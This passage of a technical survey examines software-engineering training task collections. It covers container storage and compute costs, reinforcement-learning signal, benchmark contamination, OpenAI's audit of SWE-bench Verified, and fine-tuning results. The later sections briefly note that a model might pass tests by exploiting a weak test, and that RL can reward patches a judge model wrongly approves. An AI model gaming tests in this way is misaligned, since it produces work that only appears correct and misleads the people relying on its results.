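Each attempt at a task runs in a container, and the machine running it needs a copy of the container's image. V2's images average 0.9 GB per task and SWE-Gym's average 2.5 GB. SWE-smith's images take up 2.3 GB per repository, but hundreds of tasks share each one.

A machine with 1 TB of free disk space can hold all of SWE-smith's images but only about 1,100 of V2's, or 3.5% of the collection. If a training system draws V2 tasks at random, it will have to download the images for most of them first. Grouping tasks by repository would reduce the downloads, but then the model would see many similar tasks in a row.

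Images consist of layers, and a storage system needs to keep only one copy of each distinct layer. Chen and colleagues rely on this to reduce the cost of storing SWE-Universe. The 807,693 images in SWE-Universe would take up about 730 TB at V2's average size. The saving depends on how much the images have in common, since two tasks may share an operating system and a compiler but need different packages.

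Running attempts at a task soon costs more than making the task. Pan and colleagues report in their SWE-Gym paper that one attempt with a leading model usually costs $1 or more, which is above the estimated cost of making a V2 task. Their budget for model calls limited them to 491 successful trajectories, though they had 2,438 tasks and could have sampled each one repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues used only 25,000 of their 100,000 tasks to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each task five times, and 71,498 of the 125,000 attempts succeeded, producing about 3.5 billion tokens of successful attempts. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, all the attempts would cost $12,500, several times what V2 spent on its setup agent. A team on a limited budget might therefore do better to spend more on checking tasks and less on collecting them, because a bad task wastes every attempt made on it.

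Reinforcement learning also requires repeated attempts. A training run that made eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and went through the set three times would need 240,000 containers. If starting each container and running the final tests took five minutes, that would add up to 20,000 job-hours, not much less than all of V2's builds. The containers also have to stay available while the agent works, and the runs by Chen and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns.

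Many of these attempts may teach the model nothing, because common reinforcement learning methods learn from differences between several attempts at the same task, and there are none if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Chen and colleagues therefore had the starting model try the tasks before training and removed those that were too easy or too hard. This screening adds work that a team has to repeat for each new model.

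A task that is usable for one model can therefore be useless for another. In V2's trial of seven models, gpt-oss-120b solved 14.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's share. With three attempts each, at least six in seven tasks would have given it no training signal, so the cost per task it could learn from was at least seven times the cost per task in the collection. It would probably solve some of the remaining tasks with more attempts. A stronger model could use more of the hard tasks but would find more of the easy ones trivial.

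Finished tasks still need maintenance. Stored images protect a task from most changes, but they can't preserve an outside service or a package that an agent tries to download during its attempt, so Badertdinov and colleagues plan periodic rebuilds. Rebuilding V2's 32,079 images at the original average speed would take about 1,450 job-hours, roughly 5% of the first run, because it would skip the candidates that failed.

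### Replacing the container with a model

SWE-World replaces containers with a model that predicts the results of running code, so it needs no image for each task and no download before an attempt. It could also use candidate tasks that have no working environment, such as the 64,689 raw instances released with SWE-Gym.

When a model judges patches in place of tests, there is no guarantee that the code ran. A test suite may check too little, but its result comes from executing the agent's patch. A model can overlook an error that a test would have exposed. This matters most on hard tasks, where correct patches are rare. If 5% of an agent's patches are correct, and the model judges 90% of correct patches and 90% of wrong patches accurately, then out of 1,000 attempts it would approve 45 correct patches and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewards would go to wrong patches.

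The predictions also affect the agent's work before the final verdict. An agent often finds a bug by running a command and reading an unexpected error message. If the model predicts a plausible message instead of the real one, the agent may look for the bug in the wrong place or learn to fix problems that don't exist. Reinforcement learning could make this worse because it rewards the kinds of patches that the model regularly mistakes for correct ones.

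Part of the work would probably still require containers, because a model that predicts program behaviour needs records of real runs to learn from, and developers need real runs to measure its errors. Developers could use predictions for early practice and run the tests only before granting a reward. This would keep the final test results reliable, but each task would again need a working environment.

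## Overlap with evaluation benchmarks

Teams usually test models trained on these tasks with SWE-bench Verified, which is also built from public GitHub pull requests with tests. Both the training tasks and the benchmark favour well-known projects, which have the most issues and often the best tests. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym with SWE-bench's extraction script. SWE-bench started from the most downloaded Python packages, as did Yang and colleagues.

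A pipeline that takes no precautions is therefore likely to collect benchmark tasks. A model trained on them can score well by reproducing memorized fixes, which makes its score a less reliable measure of how it would do on an unfamiliar project. Cleaning the container removes answers left in a project's Git history, but it doesn't prevent this because the model learned the fixes during training.

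### Four kinds of overlap

A small Django bug illustrates the different ways a model can encounter a benchmark task's answer. Django checked usernames against a regular expression that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in one. Pull request 11099 fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z` in two places, and the bug is now a task in SWE-bench Verified.

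A training set may contain the same pull requests as the benchmark. A pipeline can exclude them by checking repository names and pull request numbers against the benchmark's list. This check misses duplicate fixes, because projects often merge a fix a second time for an older release they still support, and the second pull request has a different number.

Training on other Django bugs teaches a model how Django organises its code. It can also reveal the fix for the benchmark task, because every Django snapshot made after the fix contains the `\Z` it added to the username check. An agent working on a later bug sees the answer if it opens the file with that check.

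Developers pretrain large models on huge amounts of web text and code, which can include the fix for a benchmark issue or discussion of it. For a Django issue, that text can include the pull request, the release notes and the current version of Django. People who build collections of training tasks can't control what that text includes.

A filter that looks for `django/django` doesn't find forks, which are copies of the repository under other owners' names. It also misses copies of a library's source code that some projects include in their own repositories.

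Installed packages can also put copies of benchmark code in a training container. Pytest is one of SWE-bench's 12 repositories, and the install recipe for `typedflow`, like many Python recipes, installs it. The container then includes pytest's source code, probably in a version that already has the fixes SWE-bench tasks require.

The table shows which overlaps each filter catches.

| Overlap | Matching pull requests | Excluding repositories | Testing only on tasks newer than the model |
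|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | Yes, except duplicates | Yes | Yes |
| Same repository | No | Yes | Catches the fix, but not familiarity with the project |
| Pretraining text | No | No | Yes |
| Copies elsewhere | No | No | Catches the fix, but not familiarity with the code |

The training method determines how much the files an agent reads affect the model. Jain and colleagues trained their models to predict the agent's thoughts and actions, so the files it opened served only as context. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 successful trajectories, totaling 30 billion tokens, and had their model learn from the environment's replies as well so that it would absorb the code in them. Under this method, any file an agent displays becomes training text, including the fixed version of a file from a benchmark task.

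### What the collections exclude

The exclusion rules fall well short of a common standard.

| Collection | Published rule | Other tasks from SWE-bench's repositories |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | Uses none of SWE-bench's repositories | Excluded |
| SWE-smith, by Yang and colleagues | Removes the 12 repositories in SWE-bench's test set | Excluded |
| R2E-Gym's smaller set, by Jain and colleagues | Removes the repositories in SWE-bench's test set | Excluded |
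| Scale-SWE, by Zhao and colleagues | Removes the repositories in SWE-bench Verified | Excluded |
| SWE-Universe, by Chen and colleagues | Removes pull requests that overlap with known benchmarks | Possible |
| SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues | None among the listed filters | Possible |
| SWE-rebench V2, by Badertdinov and colleagues | None among the listed filters | Possible |

Excluding repositories can remove a large share of a dataset. Jain and colleagues lost 3,557 of R2E-Gym's 8,135 tasks (44%) this way and trained on the remaining 4,578. They lost so many because they had taken many tasks from each of a few projects. SWE-rebench has about six tasks from each of its 3,468 repositories, so excluding 12 average repositories would remove about 74 of its 21,336 tasks. Popular projects probably contribute more than the average, but the loss would still be small.

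Badertdinov and colleagues list no rule excluding SWE-bench's repositories from SWE-rebench. One of those repositories, SymPy, seems to meet their conditions for inclusion because it is a Python project with a permissive licence and its developers discuss issues on GitHub. This doesn't prove that the collection contains SymPy tasks. Each task has a `repo` field, so anyone who wants to report a SWE-bench score can use it to find and remove tasks from SWE-bench's 12 repositories before training.

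Chen and colleagues don't name the benchmarks they compared with SWE-Universe. Their rule removes identical pull requests but not others from the same projects. Since the pull requests date from 2021 to 2025, many of their snapshots would be later than the fixes in SWE-bench.

Rules that cover only SWE-bench's 12 Python projects also don't prevent overlap with benchmarks in other languages. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Yang and colleagues introduced along with SWE-smith, has 300 tasks in nine other languages. Multi-SWE-bench covers seven languages, and SWE-PolyBench covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. For Python-only collections, the risk of overlap is mainly with SWE-PolyBench. The risk is much greater for SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 languages and favours active projects with many closed issues, which benchmark creators are also likely to choose.

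SWE-Universe also covers many languages, and Chen and colleagues report that their model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from about 31% to over 46% as it trained on SWE-Universe trajectories. They credit the collection's diversity of languages, which is plausible. But without a rule that excludes whole repositories, a training set drawn from nearly 53,000 of them may include the benchmark's own projects, and some of the gain may come from practice on those.

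An exclusion list also protects only the benchmarks that the people who wrote it knew about. Nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks and 2,277 of SWE-smith's come from pandas, which isn't in SWE-bench. If someone builds a new benchmark from pandas, every model trained on these collections will already have trained on tasks from that project.

### How much it helps to know the repository

An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much same-repository training can raise a score. They tested whether they could make a model specialize in one project, which a company might well want for its own code. They used the 22 SymPy tasks in SWE-bench Verified that date from 2022 or later.

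The training tasks were 1,276 bugs inserted into a version of SymPy from just before 2022 by editing its syntax tree. A stronger model then produced 700 trajectories on these tasks. Because this version of SymPy was older than the test tasks, it couldn't contain their fixes. A higher score would have to come from knowing the project better, or from luck.

| Model | Training compared | Without SymPy specialisation | With SymPy specialisation |
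|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 700 trajectories from 100 repositories, or 700 from SymPy | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| 32B, already trained on SWE-smith | No further training, or 700 more trajectories from SymPy | 33.3% | 42.4% |

The gains are 7.6 and 9.1 percentage points. The 7B comparison is cleaner because both models were trained on the same number of trajectories, while the 32B specialist also had more training overall. Yang and colleagues report only slight losses on other projects.

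With 22 tasks, though, these gains amount to fewer than two extra tasks for the 7B model and two for the 32B model. The percentages would be consistent with three attempts per task, which would mean 9 and 14 successes out of 66 for the 7B models and 22 and 28 for the 32B models. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance in each attempt but don't add tasks. A score of 33.3% on 22 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or twice the measured gain.

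Even so, a gain of this size would matter. Yang and colleagues reported an 8-point lead for SWE-smith over SWE-Gym, and Scale-SWE led both by about 9 points. If only one collection in such a comparison included the benchmark's repositories, that exposure might explain the whole lead. All three collections exclude SWE-bench's repositories, so this particular problem doesn't affect those comparisons.

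All 700 trajectories in the experiment were on one project. A mixed collection would usually give a model far less practice on any one benchmark project, so the effect would probably be smaller. But real tasks dated later than the benchmark's could also reveal the fixes for the benchmark's issues, which the experiment was designed to prevent.

### Testing on tasks newer than the model

Excluding benchmark repositories from the training tasks doesn't remove them from the model's pretraining data. It is more reliable to test a model on problems that didn't exist when its developers trained it. For the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Badertdinov and colleagues record when each issue and pull request was created. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if the evaluation includes issues older than the model's release.

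The release date is a cautious choice, because developers usually stop collecting training data some time before they release a model. But if someone later fine-tunes the model on newer tasks, the relevant date is that of the newest training task.

Developers often adjust their agent programs and prompts on subsets of SWE-bench, which can raise a score even if the model was never trained on a benchmark task. To address this kind of overfitting, Badertdinov and colleagues use one simple agent program and the same prompts for every model on the leaderboard. They also run each model five times.

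They then compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. The first two columns of figures give the average resolve rate in percent.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7 | 21.3 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2 | 21.9 | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 62% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 76% |
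| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 82% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 65% |

Every model did worse on the fresh tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the scores on SWE-bench Verified. If contamination were the only cause of the gap, having seen the Verified tasks before would have to let DeepSeek-V3-0324 solve about 23% of those it would otherwise fail.

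But the fresh tasks are also less carefully selected, because they went through automatic filters instead of human review. Besides limiting language, issue length and changed files, the filters allow at most 500 words in a solution patch and 50 fail-to-pass tests per task. They also require that a model rated the task as easy or moderately difficult, but they don't use the model's ratings of issue clarity or test quality. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower the scores.

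GPT-4o's scores from 2024 suggest how large this effect can be. It scored 16% on the original SWE-bench, which was 48% of its score on SWE-bench Verified. Both sets come from the same repositories and had been public for the same length of time, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of that gap. If DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost the same proportion through weaker selection, it would score about 19% on the fresh tasks, compared with its actual score of 21.3%.

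Selection could therefore explain the entire gap, but this hasn't been established, because the original SWE-bench also includes large, difficult tasks that SWE-rebench's filters would remove. A model that had no SWE-bench data in its training would help separate the two explanations, but all seven models were released after SWE-bench.

Comparing the two DeepSeek models avoids part of this problem, since any difference in task quality affects both. The March 2025 version leads the December 2024 version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 0.6 points on the fresh tasks. This would be expected if the later version had seen more material related to SWE-bench, but it is weak evidence. The later version leads by 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025, and by about 1 point when both sets of newer tasks are combined.

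Pan and colleagues noticed a similar drop with SWE-Gym, where models scored consistently lower than on SWE-bench. They mention overfitting to SWE-bench as one possible reason. Task difficulty is another, since the average solution patch in SWE-Gym edits 70 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

### January against March and April

The tasks from January 2025 went through the same filters as those from March and April, so differences in filtering don't affect a comparison between the two periods. A model that had learned the January fixes should do worse on the later tasks than on the January ones.

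Badertdinov and colleagues ran this comparison on 11 models, testing two of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 13 pairs of scores. Only GPT-4.1's score declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

The four models released before March 2025 can serve as a control group, because they are very unlikely to have seen the fixes from either period. All four scored slightly higher on the later tasks, by an average of 1.9 points. The nine pairs of scores from newer models show almost no change on average. If the later tasks were a little easier, the newer models should also have scored higher on them, so the lack of a gain could be a faint sign of contamination.

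The samples are too small to show this reliably. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks from January and 105 from March and April. With 105 tasks, a score near 21% has a standard error of up to 4 points from the choice of tasks alone. Badertdinov and colleagues report smaller errors, mostly around 1 point, because they measure only how much a model's score varies between runs on the same tasks.

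The test would also have found little if the newer models' training data ended in 2024, because those models would not have seen tasks from either period. The comparison mainly shows that the fresh tasks were about equally hard in both periods, so the large gap to SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to come from one unusually hard batch.

The 294 tasks in this benchmark are part of the public SWE-rebench collection, so a team that trains on the whole collection also trains on the benchmark. The benchmark tasks all come from issues created in 2025, and each task has a creation date, so a team can avoid this overlap by excluding tasks from that year. Even then, the training data of models released later may include the fixes from GitHub.

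A leaderboard of this kind therefore needs a constant supply of new tasks, and someone has to run the older models on them too to keep the scores comparable. One run of DeepSeek-V3 over the 294 tasks took about 7 hours on 16 GPUs, so five runs of that one model take roughly 560 GPU-hours.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

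Its staff selected the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, which is 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests demand implementation details that the issue doesn't mention. One task asks for Python's type hints to appear in diagrams made by the code checker pylint. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately.
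- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests check for extra functionality. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the problem statement describes only one.
- Another 7 tasks (5.1%) have other defects.

The pipelines for training tasks already have remedies for both examples. An interface hint like those in SWE-rebench V2 would give the agent the name `get_annotation`. SWE-rebench excludes pull requests linked to several issues, which would remove the SymPy task.

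The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. All 82 had passed screening by three reviewers in 2024, so even that much human review let through many unfair tasks.

Flawed tasks make contamination easier to notice. A model can solve a sound task through skill, but one that meets an unstated requirement may have seen the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

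That knowledge probably came from Django's release notes or from later versions of the code. Neither is part of SWE-bench, so removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this.

To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the issue, the solution patch and the tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. Staff then reviewed the clearest cases by hand.

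All three models could reproduce parts of some fixes or problem statements. The published examples differ in how much they prove.

Given only the identifier of the username task, `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash produced a close version of the issue and the complete fix, including the correct line numbers. Its training data probably included the pull request or a copy of the task.

GPT-5.2 was given an identifier and part of the issue title for another Django task, which asks for the login code to skip a database query when there is no username. It reproduced the new condition from the real fix word for word. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact solution patch, but the model put the two new lines too early in the function, where they would reject logins in projects that use a different name for the username field. Remembering this much of the fix would still give the model a large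 head start, though it would need to correct the placement.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of exposure to the fix. GPT-5 generated a prompt that described the change to the astronomy library Astropy and requested the code that the pull request had altered. Claude correctly reproduced a comment and four lines of code, but the pull request deleted these lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix. The output shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy's old source code, which could have been in its training data without the pull request or the benchmark.

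OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised any score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of their requirements from a project's conventions rather than remembered them. Memory may also have helped on sound tasks, where nobody would notice. The examiner was persistent and knew the answers, so the questioning may have drawn out more than a model recalls while fixing a bug.

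OpenAI applied the same questioning to SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model reproduced a complete solution patch. The method of questioning is therefore less likely to explain the strong signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until it later audited that benchmark.

OpenAI recommends that experts write the tasks for future benchmarks privately. If a benchmark has to be public, OpenAI suggests protecting it with a password or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the benchmark from their training data. A canary string works only on copies that include it. The original issues and pull requests on GitHub do not have one, and anyone who collects public code for training will collect them as well.

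## What models gain from training on these tasks

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on trajectories from SWE-Gym, and it resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, Song and colleagues started from the same model, used tasks from SWE-Gym and two other public collections, and reached 57.8%. Much of that gain probably comes from a better teacher and longer attempts, though some comes from the newer collections.

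Almost all the results below are scores on SWE-bench Verified. Differences between models with the same base model are more informative than the scores themselves, because the benchmark is contaminated and contains flawed tasks.

### Imitating a stronger model

Fine-tuning on trajectories resembles ordinary training on text. The trainers join the problem statement, the teacher's thoughts and commands, and the container's replies into one long document. The student model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it by minimising

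$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives it, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens used in training and 0 for the rest. Song and colleagues set $m_t$ to 0 for the container's output, so their student learns to write commands without learning to predict what they return.

Loss masking can also handle a teacher's mistakes. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes keeping the faulty parts of a trajectory in the document but leaving them out of the loss. The student sees how the teacher recovered from an error but isn't trained to make the error itself.

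Keeping the teacher's thoughts in the training data also helps. Jain and colleagues' 32B model had a resolve rate of 34.4% when trained on both thoughts and actions, and 30.4% when trained on actions alone.

The table shows the main fine-tuning results on SWE-bench Verified. The base model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the first four rows. In the last row it is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The results from 2024 and 2025 are of historical interest, since much stronger open models now exist.

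| Training tasks | Year | Teacher | Successful trajectories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench) | 2026 | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | 6.2% | 57.8% |
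| Scale-SWE | 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | 22.0% | 64.0% |

Early student models learned, in part, to keep working. The 32B model used by Pan and colleagues repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning and in 23.8% afterwards. Its average run grew from about 25 turns to 32.

The SWE-smith model still tended to repeat itself. In more than a quarter of its runs, it issued the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to page through a file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in under 4% of runs. Yang and colleagues found that a run with a repetitive sequence of length ten had an 89% chance of failure. Changes to the agent program could break up the repetition but didn't seem to raise the resolve rate, so the repetition may be more a symptom of a run already going wrong than the cause of its failure.

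### How much of the gain comes from the tasks

In the 2024 and 2025 rows, the number of trajectories rises with each row and the teachers differ, so the rows can't be read as a ranking of the collections.

SWE-smith's experiments give a rough idea of how much the number of trajectories and the choice of teacher matter. A student trained on 500 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o resolved 28.2% of the benchmark tasks. With ten times as many trajectories, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it resolved 40.2%. Changing both the quantity and the teacher therefore raised the score by 12 points, compared with a gap of 19.6 points between the published SWE-Gym and SWE-smith models.

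The experiment can't separate those two causes. Yang and colleagues also filled the larger set with the kinds of bug that had worked best in their earlier tests, so a little of the 12 points may come from task selection. The other 7.6 points are roughly the gap between the two collections at equal quantity, and that comparison used different agent programs.

Newer results support the same conclusion. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on SWE-Gym's tasks while comparing task collections, and it resolved 54.8%. A model trained on the same tasks in 2024 resolved 20.6%. The newer model had a better base, but that explains only part of the difference, because it gained 32.8 points over its base, while the 2024 model gained 13.6.

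Quantity alone might account for a good part of Scale-SWE's 9-point lead in that comparison. The team made five attempts at each task and says it used the same procedure for the other collections. If so, SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks can't have produced more than 12,190 successful trajectories, about a sixth of the 71,498 from Scale-SWE.

SWE-Master gives the cleaner comparison with 2024 because the base model is the same. Its training trajectories could be up to 80,000 tokens, whereas those from SWE-Gym averaged about 19,000. In the evaluation, the model could take up to 150 turns per task. Its resolve rate climbed as Song and colleagues raised this limit from 25, and levelled off only beyond 125. The SWE-smith model had to stop after 75 steps, so it might have scored higher with a higher limit.

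### Where more trajectories stop helping

Pan and colleagues trained models on a quarter, a half and all of their 491 trajectories, and the 32B model was still improving with the full set. They concluded that their budget for running the teacher model was limiting further gains, and that the number and variety of tasks were not yet doing so.

R2E-Gym extended the measurements to larger training sets, from 100 trajectories to 3,200. The 14B model's performance began to level off at about 800 trajectories. The 32B model kept improving, though each additional trajectory helped less. Jain and colleagues think the larger model's capacity explains the difference. If they are right, a team training a small agent needs far fewer successful trajectories than the big collections can provide.

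Song and colleagues report the longest of these curves. Their model's score rose from 6.2% to 57.8% over about 60,000 training samples, with gains flattening after 48,000, which they call a saturation point for imitation. But the selected trajectories in their table total only 12,567, and they don't explain the difference.

They may have counted repeats, since they trained for five passes over the data and five times 12,567 is 62,835. If so, the curve flattens near the end of the fourth pass, which would show that more training on the same trajectories stops helping, but not whether new trajectories would help. Someone deciding whether to build another 10,000 tasks would need to know which interpretation is right.

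### Number, variety or difficulty

No published experiment varies all three while holding everything else fixed, and the partial ones disagree.

The best evidence that training on a wider variety of repositories helps comes from SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 trajectories each, drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. The resolve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling helped by about the same amount. All the tasks used bugs made by modifying the code's syntax tree, so differences in how the tasks were made can't explain the gain.

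Pan and colleagues saw no such effect in 2024. Training on repositories added one at a time in alphabetical order worked about as well as training on random samples of the same size. But their experiment had at most 294 distinct tasks from 11 repositories, so it could hardly have detected a logarithmic trend. The later near tie between SWE-Gym and SWE-smith is harder to explain this way, because SWE-smith has more than ten times as many repositories. Its bugs may be too alike for the extra repositories to make a difference.

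Studies measure task difficulty in different ways. The SWE-smith experiment that found no trend with difficulty used a model's rating of each task. Song and colleagues instead had their teacher models attempt every task 3 to 12 times and counted the successes. Most tasks were solved either every time or never, and the team kept only those with mixed results.

This filter raised the resolve rate from 54.2% to 57.8%. The unfiltered model was trained on a random sample of all successful trajectories, which already excluded tasks that no teacher solved, so the whole gain must come from removing tasks that the teachers always solved. The gain is 18 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

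Two earlier teams reached a similar conclusion. When a teacher model attempts every task many times, most of its successes come from easy tasks, which then dominate the training set. Yang and colleagues therefore limited the number of trajectories per task. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues found that a cap of two trajectories per task did slightly better than using all of them. Too many trajectories from the same easy task may do more harm than easy tasks themselves, which would be consistent with the lack of a trend in the difficulty ratings.

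How easy a task is depends on the teacher. The next table shows the results when Song and colleagues ran teachers from late 2025 on task collections from 2024 and 2025.

| Collection | Tasks attempted | Solved at least once | Successful trajectories | Kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 44% | 5,685 | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 65% | 10,861 | 66% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 71% | 18,398 | 13% |

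R2E-Gym produced the most successes but contributed the fewest trajectories to the final set, probably because the teachers solved so many of its tasks on every attempt. SWE-rebench, whose tasks came from 1,429 repositories, supplied 57% of the final set. The team also ran the teachers on 14,103 SWE-smith tasks but lists no trajectories from them in the final set.

### Learning from the model's own successes

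Training a model by imitation requires a better model to imitate. A team training one of the strongest models may not have one, so it matters whether a model can improve by training on its own attempts.

Pan and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, their fine-tuned 32B model worked in OpenHands, an agent program that lets the model choose each step. It attempted each SWE-Gym task six times and succeeded in 868 attempts, about 6% of the total. The team then trained a fresh copy of the base model on these successes and the 491 from the teachers. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, the resolve rate fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

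The team suspects that the learning method was too simple or the base model too weak. The data mixture may also have contributed, since nearly two thirds of the examples came from the weaker agent, on tasks it could already solve. These may have diluted the better behavior in the teachers' examples.

The second attempt used MoatlessTools, which gives the model a fixed workflow and fewer decisions to make. The models tried each of 230 easier SWE-Gym tasks 30 times, trained on at most two successes per task, and then repeated the process.

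| Model | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 32B | 19.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

The 32B model gained two tasks out of 300 and the 7B model gained nine. Neither gain clearly exceeds chance, though people sometimes cite this result as a success. The drop with OpenHands was 20 tasks, about two and a half times its standard error, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

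### Why some tasks carry no signal

Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts, but it learns from the failures as well. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt is judged against the others. Write $R_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ for the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation of those rewards. The usual formula, which *GLM-5* also gives, is

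$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Song and colleagues use a variant that drops the division and compares each attempt only with the other ones:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

If one of four attempts passes the tests, the variant gives the successful attempt an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of $-\frac{1}{3}$. If all four pass or all four fail, each attempt's reward equals the average of the others' rewards, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though the containers and tests ran.

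If the model solves a task with probability $p$ in each independent attempt, the chance of a mixed group is

$$\Pr(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

Larger groups make many of the hard tasks usable for training, but they take more computing time. Finding one success on a task with $p = 1\%$ takes 100 attempts on average, and each attempt needs a container and perhaps an hour of work. Song and colleagues used groups of 4. *GLM-5* describes groups of 32 for its reasoning stage, which covers mathematics, science, coding problems and tool use.

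The average reward doesn't show how many tasks are useful for training. SWE-Master's average reward was 0.35 when reinforcement learning began. If the model had a 35% chance of solving each task, about 81% of its groups of four attempts would be mixed, meaning they contained both successes and failures. If it always solved 35% of the tasks and never solved the others, the average would be the same, but no group would be mixed.

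The number of useful tasks in a collection therefore changes during training. As the model improves, it begins to solve some hard tasks occasionally, while other tasks become too easy to be useful. Screening the tasks only once with the starting model, as Chen and colleagues did, can discard some of the best ones, because tasks that are too hard at first might become useful later.

A task that the model never solves may also be broken. *GLM-5* describes keeping mathematics and science problems that its predecessor rarely or never solved but stronger models could. The same check would work for mined tasks. One success by a stronger model shows that a solution can pass the tests, though the model might have guessed an unstated name or exploited a weak test.

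### What reinforcement learning has added

| Model or experiment | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (2025) | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | – | 42.2% |
| Nebius (2025) | Qwen2.5-72B | SWE-bench Verified | – | 39.0% |
| SWE-Master (2026), small | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| SWE-Master (2026), large | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
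| SWE-Universe (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (2026) | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | – | 75.3% |

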